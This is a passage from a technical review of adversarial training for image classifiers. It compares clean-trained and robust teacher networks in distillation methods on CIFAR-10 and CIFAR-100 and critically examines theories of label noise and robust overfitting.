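ARD, RSLAD and IAD also use clean targets, since their robust teachers make predictions on the clean image. Researchers disagree only about which images the teacher should be trained on.

Zhou and Pei say the ARD, RSLAD and IAD experiments all gave unsatisfactory results when a clean-trained teacher replaced the large robust one, but they don't quote the figures.

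Those experiments compare a clean-trained teacher with a robust one. A clean-trained teacher could do worse than a robust one and still be better than no teacher, and the support for LTD comes from the comparison with no teacher. Training a robust teacher also takes about ten times as much computation as training an ordinary network, according to Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*.

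### LTD and the temperature of the teacher

Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, argue that hard labels misrepresent ambiguous images, such as a vehicle that looks partly like a car and partly like a truck. They train a network on clean images, freeze it, and use its softened predictions in place of the true labels in TRADES:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LTD}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(T^{\tau}(x),f(x)\big)+\lambda\,D\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)$$

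D is the KL divergence. The teacher directly influences only the robust model's clean output, and the second term carries that influence to the adversarial output, f(x′).

With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, LTD had 85.63% clean and 55.09% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, Chen and Lee combined LTD with AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights. Clean accuracy rose from 60.38% to 64.32% and AutoAttack accuracy from 28.86% to 31.13%.

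The teacher may not deserve all the credit for the gain over TRADES. LTD's attack uses the true label, while the TRADES attack uses the KL divergence, and Chen and Lee cite earlier work in which this change improved the robustness of TRADES by itself. Their temperature sweep is a cleaner test of the soft labels:

| Teacher temperature | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
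| 1 | 84.51 | 54.38 |
| 3 | 85.48 | 55.03 |
| 5 | 86.20 | 55.09 |
| 10 | 84.72 | 53.56 |
| 12 | 77.45 | 43.85 |
| 15 | 94.72 | 0.00 |

At temperature 1, the predictions of a clean-trained CIFAR-10 network are close to hard labels, yet LTD's robust accuracy with these targets was already 1.3 points above that of TRADES. Softening the labels added another 0.7 points of robust accuracy and 1.7 points of clean accuracy. Much of LTD's robust gain may therefore come from the attack or other training settings.

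Suppose the teacher's logits for three classes are 10, 5 and 0. At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. At temperature 5, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the target shows the second class as a plausible alternative. At temperature 15, they are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, and the target gives little information about which classes resemble the image.

Chen and Lee attribute the collapse at high temperatures to gradient masking, in which the network's gradients stop leading attacks to effective perturbations. Robust accuracy during training was almost 100%, but AutoAttack broke the network completely. Defensive distillation, an older method, had the same weakness. It softened both the teacher's and the student's outputs during training, then returned the student to temperature 1 after training, which made its logits τ times larger and its gradients nearly vanish. LTD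 keeps the student at temperature 1 throughout, which prevents gradient masking at moderate teacher temperatures.

Chen and Lee also tried a robust teacher but rejected it because the student's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 82%. They don't report the student's robust accuracy. So part of the disagreement over teachers may come from different priorities, since the case for robust teachers rests mainly on robust accuracy.

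### Does the size of the robust model matter?

Zhou and Pei offer another explanation for the conflicting results. They suggest that a clean-trained teacher gives good targets that small networks find too hard to learn. To test this, they put a clean-trained teacher into five methods and trained robust models of two sizes. The table gives clean accuracy followed by PGD accuracy, in per cent:

| Method | WideResNet-34-10 | ResNet-18 |
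|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, no teacher | 86.84 / 56.83 | 83.92 / 51.71 |
| ARD | 88.84 / 58.22 | 80.11 / 48.60 |
| IAD | 87.65 / 60.65 | 79.82 / 49.71 |
| RSLAD | 87.91 / 60.46 | 86.93 / 46.00 |
| LTD | 84.42 / 58.80 | 80.85 / 50.80 |
| LBGAT | 88.70 / 59.64 | 77.85 / 45.80 |

With the larger network, all five methods had PGD accuracy 1.4 to 3.8 points higher than plain adversarial training, but with ResNet-18 all five were 0.9 to 5.9 points lower. Zhou and Pei write that clean accuracy moved in the same direction, but there are two exceptions: LTD lowered it on the larger network, and RSLAD raised it on ResNet-18.

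The ResNet-18 results behind the pattern across five methods may reflect poor training as well as limited capacity. In their main comparison, Zhou and Pei list LBGAT on ResNet-18 at 78.93% clean and 42.68% AutoAttack accuracy, while Waseda and colleagues reached 85.50% and 49.26% with the same method and architecture. Zhou and Pei's PGD figures for LBGAT also differ by almost four points between the two tables. The size test includes no AutoAttack results. Each method also changes more than the teacher, so the comparison with plain adversarial training doesn't isolate the teacher's effect.

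A 2024 experiment by Al-Najjar and colleagues contradicts the idea that ResNet-18 is too small to benefit. They used a clean-trained ResNet-18 to teach another ResNet-18, with no true labels in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\beta\big[D(f(x),T(x))+D(f(x'),T(x))\big]+D(f(x),f(x'))$$

Here D is the mean squared error between logits. Clean and AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three runs, were as follows:

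| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.96 / 47.17 | 56.41 / 22.49 |
| TRADES | 84.09 / 50.26 | 57.23 / 23.83 |
| Clean-trained teacher | 86.33 / 50.56 | 62.25 / 24.20 |

The method improves on TRADES mainly in clean accuracy, which rises by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on CIFAR-100. The robust gains of 0.3 and 0.4 points are small, especially since Al-Najjar and colleagues tried five values of β for their own method but took the TRADES weight from earlier work. Still, the clean-trained teacher didn't reduce robustness in a small network.

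The choice of loss may explain part of the conflict with Zhou and Pei. When Al-Najjar and colleagues replaced squared error with an unsoftened KL divergence, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 47.26% to 49.91% across the five values of β, always below TRADES. But on CIFAR-100, the KL version with β = 0.1 had the highest robust accuracy of all, at 25.09%. A small network can therefore learn from a clean-trained teacher, but the result depends on how the loss compares their outputs.

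### CKTAT: making the clean target easier to learn

To help small networks use a clean-trained teacher, Zhou and Pei propose CKTAT. They train the teacher on clean images and copy its weights into the robust model before adversarial training begins, so the robust model doesn't have to relearn the same features. They also soften the teacher's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CKTAT}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(x),f(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

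Unlike LTD, CKTAT applies the teacher directly to the adversarial output. The second term is the agreement term from TRADES. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the temperature had a large effect:

| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 81.64 | 81.97 | 82.82 | 82.93 | 83.45 | 83.09 |
| PGD accuracy (%) | 53.40 | 53.60 | 54.71 | 56.13 | 56.81 | 56.41 |

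Removing the teacher term lowered clean accuracy from 83.45% to 82.20% and PGD accuracy from 56.80% to 55.34%. At temperatures from 1 to 3, however, PGD accuracy was lower with the teacher than without it, and at temperature 1 clean accuracy was lower too. In this experiment, the clean target improved robustness only when the temperature was high enough to soften it sufficiently.

Zhou and Pei don't say what replaced the teacher term. The agreement term alone can't train a classifier, so the true label probably took the teacher's place. If it did, the difference of about 1.5 points under PGD measures the benefit of a softened clean target over a hard label.

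Starting from clean-trained weights contributed a similar amount. Without it, CKTAT had 82.50% clean and 55.72% PGD accuracy. LTD also seemed to benefit, since its PGD accuracy on ResNet-18 was 54.34% with these starting weights and 50.80% in the earlier size test. Some of the gain that papers attribute to clean predictions could therefore come from the clean-trained weights.

The weight β on agreement with the model's own clean output controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With β = 0, CKTAT had 86.54% clean and 50.01% AutoAttack accuracy, so the softened teacher alone produced a fairly robust network. Raising β to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points, to 83.45%, and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.9 points, to 51.87%.

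Both versions were more robust than TRADES, which had 82.40% clean and 48.72% AutoAttack accuracy. They were also more robust than plain adversarial training, which had 83.92% clean and 43.77% AutoAttack accuracy, but this lead is harder to interpret because robust overfitting may have weakened the baseline. Its figures are close to what Wu and colleagues measured at the last checkpoint of an overfitted run.

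### Clean-trained networks as labellers

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) uses a clean-trained network to label perturbed images instead of clean ones. Its developers argued that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further away than necessary in some directions, which lowers clean accuracy. HAT therefore doubles the perturbation to make a helper example and trains the robust model to classify it as the wrong class that the clean-trained network predicts under attack. The rest of the loss is the same as in TRADES. In the comparison by Al-Najjar and colleagues, HAT had 85.45% clean and 49.68% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 1.4 points above TRADES on clean accuracy and 0.6 points below it on robustness. Zhou and Pei found almost no difference in clean accuracy but a 1.4-point gain in robustness.

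Robust self-training uses a clean-trained network to label additional images, then adds them to the adversarial training set. The network's predictions don't replace the existing labels, so the gain comes from more data. Chen and Lee describe a related experiment in which 200,000 extra images made TRADES significantly more robust on CIFAR-10. They left such methods out of their comparison because the added images far outnumber the 50,000 in the original training set. The benefit is consistent with the finding by Raghunathan and colleagues that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less as the training set grows, but it provides little evidence on whether clean predictions are better targets than true labels.

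### Clean inputs and clean training in certified models

Certified training gives a clearer test of what a clean-trained teacher contributes. It aims to produce networks whose robustness can be proved by a program called a verifier. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted perturbation can change the prediction. Ordinary adversarial training rarely produces networks with provable robustness. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports a teacher trained on CIFAR-10 that had 73.26% AutoAttack accuracy at 2/255, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the images it tried.

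De Palma started from CC-IBP, a method that trains on a blend of attack results and guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs. The new version, CC-Dist, also pulls the network's internal features under perturbation towards a frozen teacher's features on the clean image. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with different teachers:

| Teacher | Image given to the teacher | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
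|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of six runs) | – | 79.83 | 63.51 |
| Clean-trained | Clean | 81.48 | 62.52 |
| Robust | Clean | 81.55 | 64.60 |
| Robust | Adversarial | 81.39 | 64.15 |

Both kinds of teacher raised clean accuracy by about 1.7 points, but the robust one also raised certified accuracy, while the clean-trained one lowered it by a point. With the robust teacher, features from the clean image worked slightly better than features from the adversarial one, so the drop in certified accuracy came from the teacher's clean training rather than from clean inputs. De Palma gave the clean-trained teacher a smaller weight in the loss than the robust one, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

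The robust teacher helped consistently in De Palma's main experiment, where six runs averaged 81.59% clean accuracy and 64.43% certified accuracy. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared output probabilities instead of features. Before adding any certification loss, they tested which of the student's outputs should copy a robust teacher's clean prediction. Teacher and student had the same architecture. The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

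| Training target | At 2/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 88.67 / 72.41 | 78.95 / 42.48 |
| $f(x)\leftarrow T(x)$ | 89.89 / 30.72 | 81.32 / 0.52 |
| $f(x')\leftarrow T(x)$ | 88.64 / 73.62 | 77.08 / 41.64 |
| Both, as in RSLAD | 87.88 / 73.32 | 76.47 / 42.38 |

A student that copied the teacher only on clean images lost more than 41 points of robust accuracy at both perturbation sizes. When it was trained to give the same clean predictions on adversarial images, it was about as robust as the teacher. So a robust teacher's clean predictions make a student robust only if the student also trains on adversarial examples.

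A soft target also limits how far apart the student's logits need to be. Melis and colleagues show that the student matches the teacher when the gap between any two of its logits is

$$z'_i-z'_j=\log\frac{T_i(x)}{T_j(x)}$$

If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the student matches it best when its logits for those classes differ by about 1.25. The teacher's probabilities therefore limit how large a logit gap the student is trained to produce, whereas a hard label sets no limit. A very confident teacher sets a high limit, so much of this advantage is lost when a clean-trained teacher's outputs are not softened.

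Melis and colleagues reached 65.20% certified accuracy at 2/255 by combining the target on f(x′) with a certification loss. In the same set-up, CC-Dist reached 59.80%, well below De Palma's 64.60%. Melis and colleagues used a different robust teacher and did not tune CC-Dist separately, so the size of CC-Dist's benefit appears to depend on the teacher and the tuning.

### Why strong robust teachers can fail

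A teacher's robustness doesn't guarantee that its student will be robust. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different robust teachers from RobustBench. These are four of their results:

| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Student's AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Student's fall in PGD accuracy from best to last checkpoint |
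|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 points |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 points |
| WideResNet-34-10, trained with LTD | 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 points |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. Zi and colleagues had attributed such failures to transfer robustness to the size gap between teacher and student, but Lee and Chung found that results varied widely even among teachers with the same architecture.

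Lee and Chung attribute the failures to the teachers' confidence. The unsuccessful teachers assigned almost all the probability to one class, even on images that the student's attack had perturbed. When Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the true label into a successful teacher's predictions, the student became less stable and overfitted more, even though the teacher itself had not changed.

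Lee and Chung also measured how often the student's perturbations affected the teacher much as the teacher's own worst perturbations did. This happened for 98% of training images with the LTD teacher but only 15% with the WideResNet-28-10 teacher. Their remedy, SAAD, gives an image more weight when the teacher is uncertain about its adversarial version. With the WideResNet-94-16 teacher, SAAD reached 50.34% AutoAttack accuracy, while IGDM, the distillation method it builds on, reached 44.94%.

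A follow-up by the same researchers, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, identifies the images on which a teacher's confidence most harms the student's robustness. They trained 60 ResNet-18 models, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and found 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images that none of the models learned to classify robustly. With WideResNet-34-10, there were only 1,559. If a teacher is confident about such an image, the student can reduce its loss only by memorising accidental details, which weakens its robustness on new images. The student is less likely to memorise these details when the teacher is uncertain.

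They then compared two teachers across five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on these difficult images by its entropy, which can be at most 2.30 for ten classes. Students of a teacher with an average entropy of 0.059 averaged 84.33% clean and 40.68% AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training, while students of a teacher with an average entropy of 1.882 averaged 85.10% and 50.59%. The two teachers differ in other ways, but the earlier label-mixing experiment supports the idea that teacher confidence contributes to the gap.

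This explanation also fits much of the evidence on clean-trained teachers. These networks are usually confident, so they should cause the most trouble for small robust models, which have more images they can't learn. Softening the teacher's predictions should help, as it did in CKTAT. However, neither study tested the explanation with clean-trained teachers. The uncertain teacher in the comparison was an LTD model, which had learned from the softened predictions of a clean-trained network. A clean-trained network can therefore help train a good robust teacher even if it would teach the student poorly if used directly.

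### Combining clean and robust teaching

Dual-teacher methods usually assign each teacher to the kind of image it trained on, so the clean-trained teacher guides f(x) and the robust one guides f(x′). The clean-trained teacher's prediction is therefore not a target for the adversarial output f(x′), and affects it only through the student's shared weights.

Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, released two such methods in July 2026. They extended IBD, which trains a student on a robust teacher's outputs and internal features. Double distillation adds a clean-trained teacher's predictions on clean images, and joint distillation also adds its features. The table compares them with B-MTARD, an earlier dual-teacher method that adjusts the influence of the two teachers during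 training. All students are versions of ResNet-18, and each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy:

| Method | Teachers | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | Robust | 83.62 / 51.78 | 58.28 / 29.04 |
| Double distillation | Clean-trained and robust | 84.08 / 51.69 | 59.09 / 28.26 |
| Joint distillation | Clean-trained and robust | 84.02 / 51.89 | 59.45 / 28.79 |
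| B-MTARD | Clean-trained and robust | 89.52 / 45.12 | 65.25 / 23.06 |

In these experiments, the balance between the teachers mattered more than whether a clean-trained one was included. Adding the clean-trained teacher to IBD raised clean accuracy by about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and about one point on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.3 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-100. B-MTARD raised clean accuracy much more but lowered robust accuracy by about six points on both datasets. When Takahashi and colleagues added B-MTARD's balancing rules to joint distillation on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose to 86.77% and AutoAttack accuracy fell to 47.14%.

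Takahashi and colleagues measure the trade-off by the harmonic mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy, which penalises a low score on either. In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, joint distillation, which uses two teachers, scored 64.16, and IBD, which uses one, scored 63.96. Slightly reducing the weight of adversarial images in IBD raised its score to 64.19. This adjustment thus matched the benefit of adding a second teacher, which increased training time by about half.

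A single robust teacher can also supply the guidance on clean images. Lee and Chung extended SAAD with a term that pulls f(x) towards the robust teacher's clean prediction, mainly on images where the teacher stays confident under attack. In four CIFAR-10 experiments, each averaged over three seeds, the term raised clean accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The teachers were confident ones of the kind that had failed with earlier methods, so their clean predictions remained useful despite their poor guidance on adversarial images.

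The effect of a second teacher may also depend on the student's size. For a student with 21 million parameters, Takahashi and colleagues found that joint distillation raised clean accuracy by 1.15 points over IBD and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.16. For a student with one million parameters, the gain was 0.69 points and the loss was 0.74. This agrees with Zhou and Pei's view that larger networks make better use of a clean-trained teacher, although the gain in clean accuracy didn't grow steadily with size and was only 0.16 points at five million parameters.

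## Is a clean prediction the right label for a perturbed image?

A prediction on a clean image is a correct target for the perturbed image only if the perturbation doesn't change the right answer. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) argues that perturbations do change it, so labels copied from clean images are partly wrong, and that these errors drive robust overfitting. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei) argues that a clean-trained network's prediction is close to what an ideal robust network would output on the perturbed image.

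### The label-noise argument

Dong and colleagues treat the true label of an image as a probability distribution, because some images are ambiguous. An attack might make a picture of a cat look slightly more like a dog, and so move the distribution from 90% cat and 10% dog to 70% and 30%. Adversarial training ignores the change and copies the label from the clean image. The label noise in a training set D of N examples is the share whose assigned label ỹ differs from the true label y:

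$$p_e(D)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\tilde y_i\neq y_i)$$

The true label here is a random draw from the image's true distribution over classes, so an image can count as mislabelled even when its assigned label is its most likely class. If perturbations lower the probability of the assigned class from 1 to 0.9 on every image, about 10% of the labels are noisy by this definition.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the noise in the perturbed training set D′. With probability at least 1 − δ,

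$$p_e(D')\ \ge\ A\varepsilon-B\varepsilon^2-s_N,\qquad A=\frac{(1-q)\,\sigma_m}{2L},\quad B=\frac{\sigma_M}{4},\quad s_N=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The data quality q is the average true probability of the assigned labels on the clean images. L limits how fast the true probability of the label can change as the input changes, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability near the image. The proof first shows that an attack must lower the true probability of the label by at least a minimum amount. It then shows that any gap between the true distribution and the inherited one appears as label errors, apart from a sampling term that shrinks as N grows.

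The first term grows with perturbation size and data ambiguity, so the theory predicts more overfitting from larger perturbations and lower-quality images. However, the bound rises only until ε reaches (1 − q)σ_m/(Lσ_M), after which the second term lowers it.

The theorem also assumes that the clean dataset has no labelling errors, but CIFAR-10 has some. *Soften to Defend* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows one example, a dog labelled as a cat. A more serious assumption is that the attacker works on the true distribution, so that the attack lowers the label's true probability by design. A real attack lowers the probability that a network gives the label, which can happen without any change in what the image shows.

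A second theorem covers attacks on a trained network, but its lower bound is always negative and so proves nothing. If the network's output changes at a rate of at most L_θ, the perturbation adds at most L_θε/2 to the bound. With ten classes, the allowance for the network's errors subtracts at least 2.8L_θε. Evidence for label noise under real attacks therefore has to come from experiments.

### Perturbation size, data quality and random noise

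Dong and colleagues trained a WideResNet on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of several sizes. Overfitting increased with perturbation size, and ordinary training on the same images did not show this pattern. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) also found much milder overfitting at a perturbation size of 2/255 than at 8/255.

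To vary data quality, Dong and colleagues adversarially trained ten ResNet-18 models and scored each training image by the average probability the models gave its label when the image was unperturbed. Training only on the highest-scoring images reduced overfitting at a perturbation size of 8/255.

In a third experiment, Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 images once instead of updating the attack during training. They kept the original labels and trained a new network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfitted at a perturbation size of 16/255. When they used Gaussian noise instead, it did not overfit even at 80/255. Yu and colleagues report the same for random pixels.

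These results match the theory's predictions, but they have other explanations. Larger perturbations make the task harder whether or not they change the true label, and the highest-scoring images are by definition the ones that robust models classify easily. The Gaussian comparison assumes that random noise does not change the true label distribution. But Dong and colleagues chose noise strong enough to raise the test error to about that of the adversarial set, and such strong noise probably makes images more ambiguous to people too.

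In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung explain overfitting without assuming that the true label changes. They formalise the earlier point about memorisation with a model in which each image has one informative patch and the rest is random noise. A few images carry a feature that the student can't represent. The target is the teacher's output on the clean image. If the teacher gives each of two classes a probability of 50%, a student with no evidence for either class already matches it, so the gradient on the student's output is zero. If the teacher instead gives the correct class 99.3%, the gradient is 0.49 in size and pushes the student to memorise the noise. Lee and Chung prove that this memorised noise eventually overpowers what the student has properly learned.

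They also shuffled the labels of the real images that their models could not learn robustly, and the overfitting curve stayed the same. If random labels do no further harm on these images, a slight shift in their true label distribution can hardly be causing the damage. A confident label may act like noise, even when it is correct, if the network can't learn to connect it to the image.

But if Dong and colleagues are right about the cat, a clean prediction has the same fault as the inherited label, because both describe the unperturbed image. In their theorem, the distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The hard label "cat" is therefore 0.3 away from the perturbed image's 70% and 30%, and even a perfect clean prediction of 90% and 10% is 0.2 away. Softening the clean prediction with a temperature of about 2.6 turns it into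 70% and 30%. Softening can thus correct a clean prediction without any information about the perturbed image, but only if the temperature happens to suit that image.

### The multi-view argument

Zhou and Pei start from the multi-view hypothesis, which holds that most images contain several features that would each identify the class, such as a car's wheels and headlights. In their model, each class has two features. A fraction 1 − μ of the images contain both, and the rest are split evenly between images with only the first and images with only the second. A network learns one feature first, and they ask whether it then gains anything by learning the other.

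In ordinary training, a network always benefits from learning the second feature, because it can then classify the images that contain only that feature. Under attack, each learned feature also brings a weakness. The weights that detect it include small traces of many other features, which an attacker can exploit to raise the score of a wrong class. Adversarial training gradually removes these traces, but a newly learned feature still has most of them.

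Let each feature add 1 to the score of the correct class, and let S be the total strength of the traces. The attacker exploits a fraction k₁ of it through the first feature and k₂ through the second. Learning the second feature fails to lower the robust training error when

$$(1-\mu)\left[\frac{e}{e+e^{k_1S}}-\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{(k_1+k_2)S}}\right]-\frac{\mu}{2}\cdot\frac{e}{e+e^{k_2S}}\ \ge\ 0$$

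The bracket is the loss on images with both features, and the last term is the gain on images with only the second. Zhou and Pei's example uses μ = 0.4, k₁ = 0.3, k₂ = 0.8 and S = 3:

| Features in the image | Share of images | Probability of the correct class under attack, before | After | Effect on average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 20% | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0 |
| Second only | 20% | 0 | 0.198 | −0.040 |
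| Both | 60% | 0.525 | 0.214 | +0.186 |

Learning the second feature raises the robust error by 0.147. The paper gives the exponent (k₁ + k₂)S as 2.9, but 1.1 × 3 is 3.3. This arithmetic slip doesn't change the conclusion, because the robust error would still rise by 0.102 with an exponent of 2.9.

The choice of k₂ matters much more. With the other numbers fixed, the inequality holds only if k₂ is above about 0.50. If training had already cleaned up the second feature as thoroughly as the first, making k₂ 0.3 as well, learning it would lower the robust error by 0.12. In this model, then, learning the second feature raises the network's error at first but would eventually lower it.

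Zhou and Pei assume that k₂ is large early on and don't measure it. Their claim that a network learns one feature first comes from earlier theory on multi-view data. They count only the strongest wrong class and ignore memorisation of images, which is central to the other explanations of overfitting. They also assign an image an error of 1 if the network hasn't learned the image's feature. By their own formula, a network with no evidence would split its probability evenly between the two classes and have an error of 0.5. With this corrected, the increase in robust error becomes 0.247, which strengthens their conclusion.

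Going from features to labels also requires assuming that the perturbation adds nothing that really belongs to another class, which Dong and colleagues dispute. Under that assumption, an ideal robust network would have learned both features and none of the traces, so an attack that works through the traces could not change its output. Its output on x′ would equal its output on x, which a clean-trained network approximates because it has also learned both features. Neither paper tests the assumption by asking people to label perturbed images.

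The gains from Zhou and Pei's method, CKTAT, are consistent with the argument but don't show that the robust model learned a second feature. Their other remedy, starting from clean-trained weights, should pass such features on directly. It helped CKTAT, but Wu and colleagues found no benefit with their own soft labels. AutoAttack accuracy fell from 50.38% to 49.45%, and clean accuracy from 82.41% to 82.22%. Starting from adversarially trained weights instead gave 50.11% AutoAttack accuracy and 83.66% clean accuracy.

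### Three ways to soften the label

Dong and colleagues replace the inherited label with a mixture of a prediction and the hard label. They first train a robust network of the same architecture, freeze it, and query it on the perturbed image:

$$q=\lambda\,T^{\tau}(x')+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{y}$$

Earlier work used this self-distillation, called KD-AT, with a fixed temperature τ = 2 and share λ = 0.5. The new version, KD-AT-Auto, sets τ and λ to the values that best predict the labels of perturbed validation images, which on CIFAR-10 are τ = 1.47 and λ = 0.8.

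Dong and colleagues use a single temperature for all images. They checked this choice on blended images whose true distribution they knew, and the best temperatures mostly fell between 0.5 and 1.5. They interpret this as agreement, although a temperature of 0.5 sharpens a prediction and 1.5 softens it. They acknowledge that their calibration improves the labels only on average.

Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), the averaged-copy method of Wu and colleagues described earlier, takes its soft label from the clean image. The attack uses this label too.

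Self-guided label refinement (SGLR), from Yu and colleagues, uses both images. It mixes the model's current outputs and averages them over training:

$$\tilde f=\lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(x'),\qquad \tilde p_t=\alpha\,\tilde p_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\tilde f,\qquad q=r\,\tilde p_t+(1-r)\,\mathbf{y}$$

The paper's pseudocode applies the final loss to the output on x, presumably by mistake, since the method is meant to train on x′.

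These are the results for versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each with the hard-label baseline from the same paper:

| Training labels | Image behind the soft label | Clean accuracy, best / last checkpoint (%) | AutoAttack accuracy, best / last (%) | Fall in AutoAttack accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, baseline for KD-AT | – | 82.67 / 84.91 | 47.35 / 41.42 | 5.93 |
| KD-AT | Perturbed | 82.89 / 85.49 | 48.76 / 46.33 | 2.43 |
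| KD-AT-Auto | Perturbed | 84.26 / 84.47 | 49.05 / 48.80 | 0.25 |
| Hard, baseline for ADR | – | 82.52 / 83.77 | 48.81 / 43.19 | 5.62 |
| ADR | Clean | 82.41 / 85.08 | 50.38 / 47.18 | 3.20 |
| Hard, baseline for SGLR | – | 80.7 / 82.4 | 47.7 / 40.2 | 7.5 |
| SGLR | Both | 82.9 / 83.0 | 51.2 / 50.2 | 1.0 |

At the best checkpoint, KD-AT-Auto gained 1.7 points of AutoAttack accuracy over its baseline and ADR gained 1.6. Labels that describe the perturbed image thus helped about as much as labels that describe the clean one, and they reduced overfitting more. The methods also differ in that KD-AT-Auto starts with a fully trained teacher and ADR does not.

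SGLR's larger gain of 3.5 points is partly due to a weaker baseline. This is clearer on CIFAR-100, where SGLR raised AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint from 22.7% to 27.5%, while ADR raised it from 24.95% to 26.87% and KD-AT-Auto from 24.79% to 26.36%. By the last checkpoint, it had fallen by 0.8 points for SGLR, 2.64 for ADR and 0.12 for KD-AT-Auto. All three methods also raised clean accuracy at the best checkpoint, by 3.0 points for SGLR, 0.3 for ADR and 1.5 for KD-AT-Auto.

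ADR's weight-averaged copy of the model is useful even without the soft labels. When Wu and colleagues trained with hard labels and tested the averaged copy, it had 83.71% clean and 49.93% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding ADR's soft labels, which use clean-input predictions, raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.9 points to 50.85% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points to 82.89%. On CIFAR-100, the soft labels improved both, raising clean accuracy from 53.54% to 58.30% and AutoAttack accuracy from 26.27% to 27.51%.

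### Softness or clean information?

Label smoothing is a control because it softens labels without using any prediction. It takes some probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), a study of ordinary training, argues that distillation is worthwhile only if it beats label smoothing, which doesn't need a teacher.

Yu and colleagues ran this control with a smoothing level of 0.2, which gives the correct class 82% and each of the other nine classes 2%. The smoothed model had 82.2% clean and 48.4% AutoAttack accuracy at its best checkpoint, and 84.3% and 44.6% at its last. Uniform smoothing produced 0.7 points of SGLR's 3.5-point gain in robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, and 4.4 points of its 10.0-point gain at the last. Softening the labels alone therefore reduces overfitting a good deal but adds little to peak robustness.

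The remaining gain could come from information about which classes an image resembles, from averaging predictions over time, or from better-chosen label softness, since the comparison includes only one level of smoothing. The comparison also doesn't show that clean predictions are responsible, because SGLR's label includes the output on the perturbed image too, and Yu and colleagues never vary λ, the share that the clean output contributes.

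They do vary the overall share r of the soft label. At temperature 1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to 69.1% and robust accuracy from 54.9% to 48.3%, so too much softness is harmful. In the same table, robust accuracy at r = 0 ranges from 43.7% to 45.8% across the three temperatures. The label is hard at r = 0, so temperature should have no effect, and this spread gives a rough idea of the noise in the results.

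Wu and colleagues test label smoothing as the limit of ADR at an infinite temperature. A moderate temperature worked better for robustness, and they conclude that the label needs to carry information about how classes relate. Over five runs, ADR raised average accuracy under PGD-100 from 52.60% to 54.91%, with standard deviations below 0.2 points, so its overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

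The two versions of KD-AT show how much the form of the label matters when no clean prediction is involved. Both query a robust teacher on the perturbed image. Changing only the temperature and the share of the hard label cut the fall in AutoAttack accuracy from 2.43 to 0.25 points. Dong and colleagues also added a clean-trained teacher and weight averaging at the same time. Together, these raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 49.05% to 50.03% and clean accuracy from 84.26% to 84.69%.

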